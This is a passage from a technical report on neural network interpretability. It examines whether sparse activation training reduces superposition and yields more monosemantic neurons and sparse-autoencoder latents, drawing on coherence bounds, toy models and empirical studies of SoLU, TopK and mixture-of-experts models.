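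To see where the bound comes from, suppose every active feature has strength 1, and score each feature by the dot product of its direction with the activation vector. An active feature scores at least $1-(k-1)\mu$, because each of the other active features can subtract at most $\mu$. An inactive feature scores at most $k\mu$. Every active feature therefore outscores every inactive one as long as $1-(k-1)\mu>k\mu$, which rearranges to Tropp's condition. With $\mu=0.1$ and five active features, active features score at least 0.6 and inactive ones at most 0.5. With six, the limits are 0.5 and 0.6, so an inactive feature can outrank an active one.

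An SAE's encoder does something close to this calculation. It scores all the latents at once, without first subtracting the strong features to reveal the weak ones. If a feature of strength 10 has a direction that overlaps by 0.1 with an inactive one, it gives the inactive feature a score of 1, more than an active feature of strength 0.5 would get alone. Bricken and colleagues chose this weaker method partly because they worried that iterative algorithms might recover features that the language model cannot access, whereas an SAE resembles the MLP layers that have to read the features.

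Tropp's theorem therefore does not guarantee that an SAE will succeed. It also assumes that the directions are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them. In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) treat learning the directions as a separate problem from recovering features when the directions are known. If two sets of directions explain the same activations, we cannot distinguish them by reconstruction accuracy alone.

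The guarantee is also modest at realistic sizes. For $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions, Tropp gives the lower limit

$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. At that size, even perfectly spread directions would have a coherence of 0.041, so the theorem would cover at most 12 active features. That is below the range of L0 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for testing. Recovery can still succeed beyond the bound, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. According to Shi and colleagues, basis pursuit can work with a width proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ if every small set of directions is nearly perpendicular, which is a stronger requirement than low coherence.

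The survey's result on single linear readouts is more relevant to SAEs, because an encoder computes such a readout before its ReLU. If $k$ features are active, a layer designed for the purpose can keep the readout error of every feature below $\varepsilon$ with a width of order $k^2\log n/\varepsilon^2$. At a fixed width, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to $k$. The readout of an inactive feature is at most $\varepsilon$, so an active feature stands out if its strength exceeds $2\varepsilon$. Halving $k$ would therefore halve the strength a feature needs to stand out. Training might not arrange a real layer this well, but the calculation gives a reason to expect that a lower $k$ would help.

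### How a penalty could improve the conditions

Developers cannot set $k$ directly, because in these models the number of active features comes from the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, follows *Toy Models of Superposition* in making each true feature zero with a fixed probability, before any network is involved. An activation penalty can lead the model to represent fewer of the features that the text contains, but it cannot make a feature such as Korean text rarer in the data.

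Elhage and colleagues expected this effect in *Toy Models*. They removed superposition from their toy networks by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden layer, which raised the loss. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance, especially those that do not align with a neuron. A dictionary for such a model would improve because there would be fewer features to describe. An SAE would do even better on a model that had learned only the most common words, so this kind of improvement matters little unless the language model has kept its abilities.

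Dropping features also lets the remaining ones overlap less, but the reduction in coherence is small. If a 512-neuron layer dropped three quarters of its features, going from 4,096 to 1,024, the lowest possible $\mu$ would fall only from 0.041 to 0.031, and the number of active features that Tropp's theorem covers would rise only from 12 to 16.

A penalty can also change how the remaining features are spread across neurons. A feature spread over many neurons has a larger L1 norm than an equally long vector on a few, so training should concentrate each feature on fewer neurons. Suppose every feature uses four neurons out of 8,192, with a weight of ½ on each. Two features with randomly chosen neurons share none 99.8 per cent of the time, and their overlap is then zero. If they share one neuron, the overlap is 0.25. The average overlap is lower than for directions spread over the whole layer,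 but the largest is at least 0.25, so the theorem covers only two active features.

Tropp calls coherence a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the most similar pair, and gives a finer condition based on the total overlap between one direction and several others. Under that condition too, how well features can be separated depends on which ones are active together. Features concentrated in a few neurons should be easy to separate on most tokens and hard on the few where features that share a neuron are active together. If each feature uses only one neuron and activations are never negative, two features either do not overlap or have the same direction, in which case nothing can separate them.

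The third possible benefit is that features align with neurons, but this may not help the SAE. Shi and colleagues describe two features that lie along the axes of two neurons. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. An SAE's directions can point anywhere, so it could learn either pair equally well. Sparse training that only undid such rotations would make neurons monosemantic but leave the SAE's reconstruction about as accurate as before.

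How much performance a model loses by giving up superposition depends on which resource is scarce. Elhage and colleagues expected a large loss, because many useful features are extremely rare. They guessed that people with only a modest public presence come up less than once in a million tokens. Reserving a neuron for each such person would be wasteful if neurons were the limiting resource.

Penalizing activity may reduce a model's incentive to store features in superposition. Suppose one neuron fires on citations, which make up 1 per cent of tokens, and on Korean text, which makes up another 1 per cent. Two dedicated neurons would have the same total activity and would avoid interference between the two features. Elhage and colleagues made this argument about mixture-of-experts models, which save computation on inactive blocks. Their preliminary comparisons of loss reduction per activation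 suggested that superposition is not optimal when inactive neurons use no computation. An L1 penalty also discourages activity, so the argument plausibly extends to it, provided the layer has spare neurons.

The light penalty that Elhage and colleagues proposed may not be enough. Their toy networks switched abruptly between having superposition and not having it, which gave them hope that one could eliminate it completely. If large models behave the same way, a light penalty might have no effect until its coefficient crosses some threshold.

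### What the penalty counts

The neuron that fires on both citations and Korean also shows a weakness in the case for a penalty. An L1 penalty depends on how much neurons fire, regardless of how many features make them fire, so it is the same for this shared neuron as for two dedicated ones. The penalty therefore removes the reward for using fewer neurons but doesn't favor dedicated ones.

If two features often occur together, a limit on active units can favour merging them. Under TopK, two dedicated neurons take up two of the $k$ places on a token where both features are present, while one shared neuron takes up only one. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives an effect of this kind for the latents of an SAE. It attributes polysemantic latents to features that are frequently present together, when the SAE has to reconstruct accurately with few active latents,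 whereas earlier work attributed them to correlated features. Features can often occur together without being correlated. For example, two independent features that each occur on 90 per cent of tokens have zero correlation, but both are present on 81 per cent of tokens.

That result applies to an SAE trained on a language model, but it does not transfer directly to the model's own neurons, because the language model's loss measures prediction instead of reconstruction. Even if those neurons are perfectly monosemantic, an SAE on a tight budget can represent two that usually fire together with a single latent and use the place it saves for something else. Monosemantic neurons therefore do not ensure monosemantic latents, so experiments on models with known units are useful.

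### Anthropic's counterexamples

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic listed activation sparsity as one route to models without superposition. A year later, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported having tried it. They had expected it to work but produce weaker models, which would still have been valuable for research. They abandoned it because they found counterexamples in which sparse activations did not prevent polysemanticity.

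Bricken and colleagues tested activations as sparse as "1-hot", where only one neuron can be active at a time. This rules out superposition, since no two neurons can combine to represent a feature, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. They explain the result with a toy model that has one neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D. Each feature calls for a different next token, but the neuron is either on or off, so the model can make only two different predictions.

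The toy model uses cross-entropy, the ordinary language modelling loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Assume that the features are equally common. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and divides its probability equally among the other three tokens the rest of the time. The loss is

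$$\tfrac14\cdot0+\tfrac34\ln3\approx0.82.$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln2\approx0.69$. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. In general, when several features share an activation pattern, the loss on each is the logarithm of the number of features in the group, and the average loss is lowest when the groups are equal in size. A neuron reserved for one feature leaves all the others in one large group, where the model predicts poorly.

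The preference comes from the loss function. If the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, a feature in a group of size $g$ has a squared error of $1-1/g$. The monosemantic neuron then gives an average error of $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12$, the same as the polysemantic one. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can produce such ties, and can favour monosemantic solutions when some features matter more than others. SAEs are trained on squared error, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues thought sparsity might work in a dictionary after it had failed in a language model.

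### A layer that an SAE rebuilds perfectly

The same reasoning has a direct consequence for SAEs. A slightly larger example, constructed for this report and not taken from Bricken and colleagues, illustrates it. Suppose six equally likely contexts each need a different next token, and a layer has two neurons, each either on or off, with at most one firing at a time. The layer can then produce three activation vectors: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$.

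| Arrangement | Contexts on neuron 1 | Contexts on neuron 2 | Contexts with no neuron active | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One context per neuron | 1 | 1 | 4 | $\tfrac46\ln4\approx0.92$ |
| Two contexts per neuron | 2 | 2 | 2 | $\ln2\approx0.69$ |

Training favours neurons that each respond to two contexts, even though superposition is impossible. An SAE with two latents, one along each neuron's axis, then reconstructs every activation vector exactly, with zero normalised MSE and at most one active latent. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction does not change the language model's loss. But each latent still responds to two unrelated contexts.

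More latents would not help, because both contexts on neuron 1 produce the vector $(1,0)$, and no function of that vector can tell them apart. A transcoder reads the layer's input, where the contexts may still differ, but its target output is the same for both, so training does not push it to separate them. An SAE on the residual stream might do better, because the layer adds the same vector to the stream in both contexts, which leaves any earlier difference between them intact.

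An automated interpretability score could also miss the problem. If neuron 1 fires on legal citations and Korean text, a description that mentions both will predict its activity very well.

The example depends on a severe shortage of activation patterns. With five neurons instead of two, five of the six contexts could each have their own neuron, the sixth could leave all neurons off, and the loss would be zero. A layer where eight of 8,192 neurons fire has about $5\times10^{26}$ possible sets of active neurons, so it could give many contexts their own combination. Individual neurons would then be polysemantic, but the activation vectors would differ, and an SAE might be able to separate the contexts. The most heavily penalised model that Cetin and colleagues trained is much closer to the two-neuron case, with fewer than one active neuron per layer on average.

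More broadly, Bricken and colleagues believe that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent more features polysemantically rather than fewer features cleanly, and that architectural changes cannot produce "fully monosemantic language models". The toy model supports this where features outnumber the available patterns, and so do their experiments with 1-hot activations. Neither result rules out the combined approach, in which sparse training only has to make the SAE's job easier. But the six-context example shows that this can improve reconstruction without improving anything else.

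### Features that collide when there is room

*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) argues that features can end up sharing a neuron even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For a given feature, random initial weights make one neuron slightly more responsive than the others, and training amplifies the difference. If the same neuron starts out most responsive to two unrelated features, it may end up representing both.

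The toy network in *Incidental polysemanticity* is an autoencoder with $n$ features and $m\ge n$ hidden neurons. It has an L1 penalty on its hidden activations, a ReLU on its output but none on its hidden layer, and no biases. Each input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The hidden activations are then simply the weights $W_i$ of the feature that is present, and the loss is

$$\sum_i\Big[\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\text{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2+\lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Big].$$

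The first term pulls each feature's weight vector towards length 1. The second penalises positive overlap between features, and the third is the L1 penalty. Apart from constant factors, the first term makes a feature's weight on a neuron grow in proportion to its current size, while the L1 term shrinks every nonzero weight at the same rate. Weights above the threshold

$$\theta=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2}$$

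grow, and weights below it shrink. With $\lambda=0.01$, the threshold is 0.1 when the squared length is 0.9 and rises to 0.5 when the squared length reaches 0.98. It keeps removing larger weights until only one is left.

Any two features have a chance of $1/m$ of favouring the same neuron. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them gets pushed off. If the signs are opposite, the neuron can take the value $+1$ for one feature and $-1$ for the other. The overlap is negative, the output ReLU removes it, and the two features can share the neuron at no cost. Opposite signs occur half the time, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

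$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found that the counts fitted the formula fairly well. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons. Instead of widening the layer that far, they suggest duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and training further, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. The later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024), reports that noise in the activations can produce the same effect as regularisation.

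One reader objected that the result probably depends on never showing the network two features at once. If features sometimes coincided, $+1$ and $-1$ would cancel and sharing a neuron would hurt performance, so the reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most pairs of unrelated features coincide very rarely, but agreed that the frequency needed testing.

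The same reader asked why the L1 penalty was necessary, since without it every neuron should be even more mixed. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that each neuron would then have nonzero weights for every feature, but answered that one could rotate such a layer freely, so it would make little sense to ask what a single neuron represents. With the penalty, all the weights in their experiments ended up at 0 or close to $\pm1$. This limits how far the result counts against sparse training. The L1 penalty did concentrate each feature on one neuron, as its supporters would hope, but it did not ensure that each neuron had only one feature.

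It is also uncertain how far the result applies to sparse language models. A neuron's activation in a simple ReLU MLP cannot be negative, so two features cannot share the neuron by taking opposite signs. In a gated MLP, the activation can be negative even when the gate is a ReLU, because it is multiplied by a linear factor that can be negative. AbsTopK also allows negative activations. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that two features could also share a neuron if they never occur in the same context and the rest of the network uses the context to tell them apart. That could happen in any kind of MLP.

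Two features that share a neuron by sign cause much less trouble for an SAE than for someone reading neurons. An SAE can have one latent along the neuron's positive direction and another along its negative direction, each with its own ReLU. Shi and colleagues analyse two independent features stored in one dimension this way. If each is present on 1 per cent of inputs, a ReLU decoder recovers 99 per cent of the variance of both, while the best linear decoder recovers only half. Tropp's condition would rule out this pair because their directions have an absolute dot product of 1, but it does not account for feature strengths never being negative. The latents can therefore each represent one feature even though the neuron is polysemantic. In the six-context layer, by contrast, the latents can be no cleaner than the neurons.

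### Predictions

These arguments make different predictions about a sparse model and the SAE that researchers train on its MLP neurons.

| Main effect of sparse training | SAE reconstruction at the same L0 | Model's neurons | SAE's latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drops weak features | Better | Somewhat clearer | Clearer, but with fewer features to find |
| Features rotate onto neurons | Little change | Clearer | Little change |
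| Contexts merge into the same activation pattern | Better | Polysemantic | Polysemantic |
| Unrelated features share neurons by sign | Little change or better | Polysemantic | Clearer than the neurons |

Better reconstruction alone is consistent with both the first and the third effect. To separate them, an experiment must also measure how interpretable the latents are, using tests that can detect a latent with two meanings. It also needs a loss-matched baseline, which is an ordinary dense model with the same language modelling loss as the sparse one. Without this baseline, the dictionary may be better only because the sparse model represents less. The experiment must also use normalised MSE because of the rescaling loophole.

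Varying the layer's width would also test these explanations. If contexts merge because the layer has too few activation patterns, adding neurons while keeping the number of active ones fixed should make both neurons and latents easier to interpret. If features collide because of their random starting weights, the number of polysemantic neurons should fall roughly in proportion to $1/m$ as the width $m$ grows, and duplicating neurons with a little noise should reduce it further.

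The case for sparse training is most direct for an SAE trained on the penalised neurons themselves. For an SAE trained on the residual stream, the arguments imply at most a weaker effect, and none of them implies that reconstruction must improve.

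## Do the model's own neurons become easier to interpret?

Researchers have studied the neurons of sparse models more often than SAEs trained on those models. Most of these studies find that the neurons are easier to interpret, but they use different measures of interpretability, which can disagree. The models are also made sparse through activation functions, top-k rules, expert routing or sparse weights, and hardly ever through an L1 penalty.

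### Human ratings of SoLU neurons

Elhage and colleagues ran an early and unusually large test in 2022 with SoLU, the activation function in which neurons compete through a softmax. They trained ordinary and SoLU versions of the same transformer with 1 to 64 layers, the largest having about 50 billion parameters. Three of the researchers then rated 60 random neurons from each version at five sizes, 600 in all, without knowing which version a neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater looked at about 20 passages containing its strongest activations. The rater had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of them.

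In models of up to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of ordinary neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer models, 33 and 42 per cent did. With 60 neurons per model, that 9-point gap is about one standard error, which is too small to show whether SoLU still helped at that size. The 25-point gap across the four smaller sizes is more than five standard errors. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

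Some of the gain came from the extra LayerNorm rather than from SoLU itself. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model.

Without the LayerNorm, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding it raised their performance to that of ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. To check whether the LayerNorm was restoring features that SoLU had suppressed, one author sorted about a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", some from before the LayerNorm and some from after it. The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word after the LayerNorm. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the difference was large. "Softmax Linear Units" concludes that, compared with an ordinary transformer,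 SoLU makes some features easier to study but probably makes others, which the model needs, harder to study.

They later added a warning that the ratings, which are based on a neuron's strongest activations, show only whether it is monosemantic when it fires strongly. Further experiments made them doubt that this is good evidence about the neuron as a whole, especially when training favors clean strong activations. They now consider the measure "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments". Methods that produce exact zeros are less exposed to this problem, because a later LayerNorm cannot restore a pattern that has been set to zero.

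### Sparse hidden states

In all but the last two layers, Takahashi and colleagues kept only 64 coordinates of the residual stream and set the others to exactly zero. They trained Llama-style models with 8, 16 and 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They call the residual stream's coordinates "neurons", but these are not MLP neurons.

Its main measure is token entropy. For each coordinate, let $\mu_d$ be its average response to token $d$ of the vocabulary. Then

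$$p_d=\frac{\mu_d}{\sum_{d'}\mu_{d'}},\qquad H=-\sum_d p_d\log p_d .$$

In the 24-layer dense model, the average entropy was 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers, dropped sharply around layer 6 and climbed back to between 8 and 9. In the TopK models, it stayed between 6 and 7 until the two dense layers at the end, where it rose. With natural logarithms, a coordinate that responded equally to between 400 and 1,100 of the 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of 6 to 7, and one that responded equally to about 12,000 would have an entropy of 9.4.

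The TopK coordinates are therefore more selective, but this does not show that they are monosemantic. A coordinate that fired equally on the unrelated words "work" and "seventeen" and on nothing else would have an entropy of only 0.69, while one that tracked the past tense would have a high entropy because it would respond to thousands of verbs. A second measure, semantic entropy, measures how varied the similarities are between the embeddings of the tokens to which a coordinate responds most. It fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. Semantic entropy is low whenever all pairs of tokens are about equally similar, even if none are very similar, so it can also be low for a coordinate that responds to unrelated tokens.

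The dense model is also an easy baseline to beat. Nothing in its architecture ties features to single coordinates of the stream, so few people would expect those coordinates to be interpretable. In their abstract, Takahashi and colleagues claim interpretability "comparable to SAEs", but they did not train an SAE. Supporting that claim would require a comparison with the latents of an SAE trained on the dense model's hidden states.

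Takahashi and colleagues' steering experiments are more direct evidence, because they change the model's behaviour. They added a constant of between 5 and 30 to one coordinate at every token and let the model continue "Once upon a time". Raising a coordinate in layer 19 labelled "number" produced a string of number words. Raising coordinate 894 in layer 22, labelled "work", produced a passage about a power plant and its engine. They give four examples, all from coordinates they had labelled by hand, and don't report how often steering succeeds. They also traced coordinate 894 through training. During the first thousand steps, it responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. Following a feature this way is hard with SAEs, because SAEs trained on different checkpoints may not learn matching latents.

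The paper's own results, shown in the table below, contradict its description of the TopK models' accuracy as "largely on par" with that of the dense ones. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation of a passage) are multiple-choice tests on which guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent.

| Model | Validation perplexity | ARC-Easy (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
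|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 24 layers, width 1,024 | 11.76 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| TopK, 24 layers, width 1,024 | 14.96 | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| Dense, 8 layers, width 1,024 | 14.67 | 50.0 | 28.8 |
| TopK, 24 layers, width 2,048 | 11.63 | 32.6 | 27.9 |

At the same size, TopK raised the loss by 0.24 nats, which made the 24-layer model slightly worse than a dense model with a third as many layers. Its scores on both tests fell close to chance. TopK held up on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage (33.3 per cent against 31.6). On WinoGrande, both models were at chance.

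Doubling the TopK model's width brings its perplexity back to that of the narrower dense model, but its ARC-Easy score stays more than 20 points lower. Equal perplexity does not seem to mean equal ability here, so loss-matched baselines are worth testing on other tasks too. The wider TopK model also had the lowest entropies, so a higher loss probably didn't make its coordinates selective.

The number of active coordinates, $k$, explains little of the increase in perplexity. In 8-layer models, raising $k$ from 64 to 512 lowered perplexity only from 16.13 to 15.81, while the dense model reached 14.67. The remaining gap may arise because TopK discards strongly negative values even at a high $k$, whereas AbsTopK would keep them. The benchmark scores from this experiment can't help test this explanation, because the row for $k=128$ repeats all six of the dense model's scores exactly.

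### Wide layers and a known answer

Chess is a better test because the board provides a list of things that a model's neurons ought to represent. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained 8-layer models to predict the next character in records of chess games. With 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, the board has 768 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a white knight is on f3.

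They score neurons with two measures that earlier researchers devised for SAEs. Both use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a neuron's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which it fires). Coverage finds the highest F1 score that any neuron reaches for each property, at any threshold, and averages these scores across properties. Reconstruction uses only neurons that are at least 95 per cent precise for some property and measures how well they reproduce the whole board together.

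Widening the MLP from 4 to 16 times the width of the residual stream raised coverage to 0.53. The 4-times model with an SAE of 4,096 latents reached 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters. Some of the gain from widening may be automatic, since coverage is based on the best neuron for each property and a wider layer has more candidates. In the same experiments, ReLU or top-k activations usually raised coverage, though the sparsest models did not always score highest. Yang and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty but left it out because it was hard to tune and did little to reduce the number of active neurons. Cetin and colleagues, however, used L1 to bring the share of active neurons below 1 per cent.

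Their main comparison holds the number of parameters in use on each token constant:

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

GELU, a smooth activation function, did better than both ReLU and SoLU, which does not fit well with the earlier finding that sparsity usually helps. SoLU also failed this test, which has a known answer, after passing one based on human judgement.

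MoE-X, their own design, relies on the fact that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide MLP. Placing all the experts' neurons side by side and multiplying each expert's neurons by its routing weight gives the same output, with every neuron in an unselected expert equal to zero. With 8 experts of 2,048 neurons each, the layer has 16,384 neurons, of which at most 4,096 are active on a token. MoE-X makes the layer sparser still by using ReLU inside the experts and sending each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Its router estimates that number from the mean and variance of each expert's input weights, assuming that pre-activations are Gaussian.

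With this router, replacing GELU with ReLU reduced the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. Reconstruction rose from 0.740 to 0.840, but coverage rose only from 0.404 to 0.428. With a standard router, reconstruction rose by a similar amount and coverage fell slightly. This is probably because sparse neurons are precise but narrow. A neuron that fires on only a fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, and is right 98 per cent of the time when it fires, has an F1 score of just 0.33 and adds little to coverage. Several such neurons together could still locate the knight every time.

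MoE-X has two other advantages in this comparison. It has four times as many neurons as the dense models, and it started from the weights of a trained dense model, because each expert sees only some of the tokens and would otherwise get too little training. When Yang and colleagues trained it from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, below the 0.674 of a dense model that they had trained for longer. Its coverage was still slightly higher, at 0.398 against 0.377. The large gain in reconstruction therefore depends on both the sparse architecture and starting from trained weights.

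For ordinary text, they trained small and medium models on web pages and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 1,000 units of each and predict which passages would activate them. The neurons of the small MoE-X scored about as well as the latents of an SAE on GPT-2 Small. Those of the medium model scored higher, but the medium model is also larger than GPT-2 Small. Reading the neurons directly avoids reconstruction error. Substituting the SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity on a web text corpus from 22.83 to 31.60.

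### Experts in production models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 existing language models not designed to be interpretable. They used k-sparse probing, which tests how many neurons it takes to recognise a concept. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language, they found the neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept. They trained a simple classifier on the top $k$ of those neurons, with $k$ from 1 to 64. If a classifier using one neuron does as well as one using 64, that neuron is nearly dedicated to the concept.

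In mixture-of-experts models, single neurons often came close to the best possible score, while dense models with about the same number of active parameters needed more neurons. The gap was largest with a single neuron ($k=1$) and appeared in all four categories of concept. The total number of parameters does not explain the gap, because OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B. Models that activate a smaller share of their experts on each token tended to score higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6 per cent, scored above Mixtral, which activates a quarter.

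The probing test was easier for the mixture-of-experts models, however. Herbst and colleagues tried every expert in every layer and kept the best one, which gives a model with many experts more chances of a high score. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They began with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but routing can upset that balance. A classifier that always predicts the concept is present has an F1 score of 0.67 when half of the tokens contain it and 0.95 when 90 per cent do. A high score could therefore come from the router's selection rather than the neuron. Testing each neuron on all tokens, and counting its activation as zero wherever the router did not select its expert, would separate the two effects.

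This sparsity also differs from the kind an activation penalty creates. The experts in these models use a smooth activation function, so few neurons in the experts the router selects have activations of exactly zero. The results fit the argument that superposition is less useful when inactive neurons require no computation, but they do not show what a penalty on individual neurons would do.

### Sparse activations with sparse weights

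Gao and colleagues come closer to testing activation sparsity on its own in their work on weight-sparse transformers, because they varied it separately. They trained small models on Python code and judged interpretability by circuit size. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task and counted the connections between them. Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with a comparable loss.

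Most of the models keep one activation in four. Gao and colleagues varied this share while holding the number of nonzero weights and the total number of parameters fixed. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it so much worse that other settings did better on both measures. They also found that sparse weights let a model keep more activations without its features becoming polysemantic. The best amount of activation sparsity therefore depends on the weights, and one in four may not be the right share for a model with dense weights.

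As Gao and colleagues reduced the number of nonzero weights, the residual stream's activations became sparser, as measured by kurtosis, even though training did not directly require sparsity there. If each neuron can write to only a few coordinates, training favors representing a concept in a few coordinates. An SAE on the residual stream might therefore benefit more from sparse weights than from a penalty on MLP neurons, which does not limit how many coordinates each neuron writes to.

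The units in these models are not all monosemantic. In the circuit for closing strings, one coordinate of the residual stream is positive after a double quotation mark and negative after a single one. Some units in this circuit had the same meaning across all the training data, but others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Much of this comes from the difficulty of running and training sparse weights on current hardware, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much computation sparse activations require.

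### Do monosemantic neurons cost performance?

If models rely on superposition, giving each feature its own neuron should make them worse. SoLU without the LayerNorm and the TopK language models both fit this expectation. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, go further and argue that developers should suppress monosemantic neurons during pretraining. They score an activation $z$ by its squared distance from the neuron's mean $\bar z$, relative to the neuron's variance $S^2$:

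$$\phi(z)=\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}.$$

A neuron that is usually inactive but fires strongly on one subject has a very high $\phi$ on that subject. In six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, randomly chosen neurons responded less distinctively to their best-matching label as model size increased. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that losing monosemantic neurons helps larger models perform better. They designed a regulariser that inhibits activations with high $\phi$, and report that it works in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

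The breadth of the labels could also explain the trend with size. They covered categories such as the language of a text or the programming language of a piece of code. Elhage and colleagues noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes splits into several in a larger one. For example, one neuron for hexadecimal text was replaced by separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters. Each new neuron would match the broad label less well, though it would be no less monosemantic. The score also doesn't account for meaning, so a neuron that fires rarely and strongly on two unrelated subjects scores high on both. Averaging $\phi^2$ over a neuron's activations gives their kurtosis, the kind of statistic that Gao and colleagues take as a sign of desirable sparsity. Wang and colleagues are therefore trying to reduce much the same property that sparse training increases.

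Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, dispute that there has to be a trade-off. They compared ordinary features of an image model with more monosemantic ones, obtained by either requiring non-negative features during pretraining or training an SAE afterwards. On ImageNet-100, a set of images in 100 classes, a classifier reached 66.8 per cent accuracy with either ordinary or non-negative features and 66.1 per cent with the SAE's latents. When 90 per cent of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.5 per cent with ordinary features, 48.1 per cent with non-negative ones and 45.7 per cent with the SAE's latents. On a second dataset, CIFAR-100, non-negative features were 1.8 points less accurate than ordinary ones with clean labels and 9.6 points more accurate with noisy labels.

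These features were only relatively monosemantic. For an average feature on ImageNet-100, the most common class made up 12.3 per cent of the images that activated it, up from 1.0 per cent, the level expected by chance. Sorting images into 100 classes also needs far fewer features than predicting the next word of any text, so superposition should matter less in the classifier. Zhang and colleagues show that clearer features can make a classifier more resistant to noise, but their main experiments do not test whether removing superposition from a language model would raise its loss.

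The mixture-of-experts results suggest that the tradeoff between interpretability and performance depends on whether active or total parameters are held constant. In the chess experiments, the expert models had more interpretable neurons and slightly lower loss than dense models with the same number of active parameters, but they had more parameters in total. Interpretable neurons may therefore require little extra computation per token if a developer can use a wider model.

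### Several meanings of "monosemantic"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word itself. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes five criteria that researchers use to call a unit monosemantic, and points out that a unit can pass one and fail another. The studies above cover four of them:

| Criterion | Who tested it, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on a coherent set of inputs | Elhage and colleagues, human ratings; Takahashi and colleagues, entropies | Better with SoLU and TopK |
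| Reliably detects a concept | Yang and colleagues, chess properties; Herbst and colleagues, probes | Better with experts; worse with SoLU or ReLU in a dense model |
| Has a short description | Yang and colleagues, predictions by a judge model | Small MoE-X about level with an SAE on GPT-2 Small |
| Plays a single causal role | Takahashi and colleagues, steering; Gao and colleagues, circuits | Works in selected cases |
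| Cannot be split into smaller components | Nobody | Unknown |

The paper argues that only two criteria define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that causally affects the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either evidence of monosemanticity or qualities that make a unit convenient for people. By this standard, the human ratings and entropies support a claim of monosemanticity in sparse neurons but do not establish it. The hand-checked circuits of Gao and colleagues come closest to meeting the causal requirement, but they cover only three tasks.

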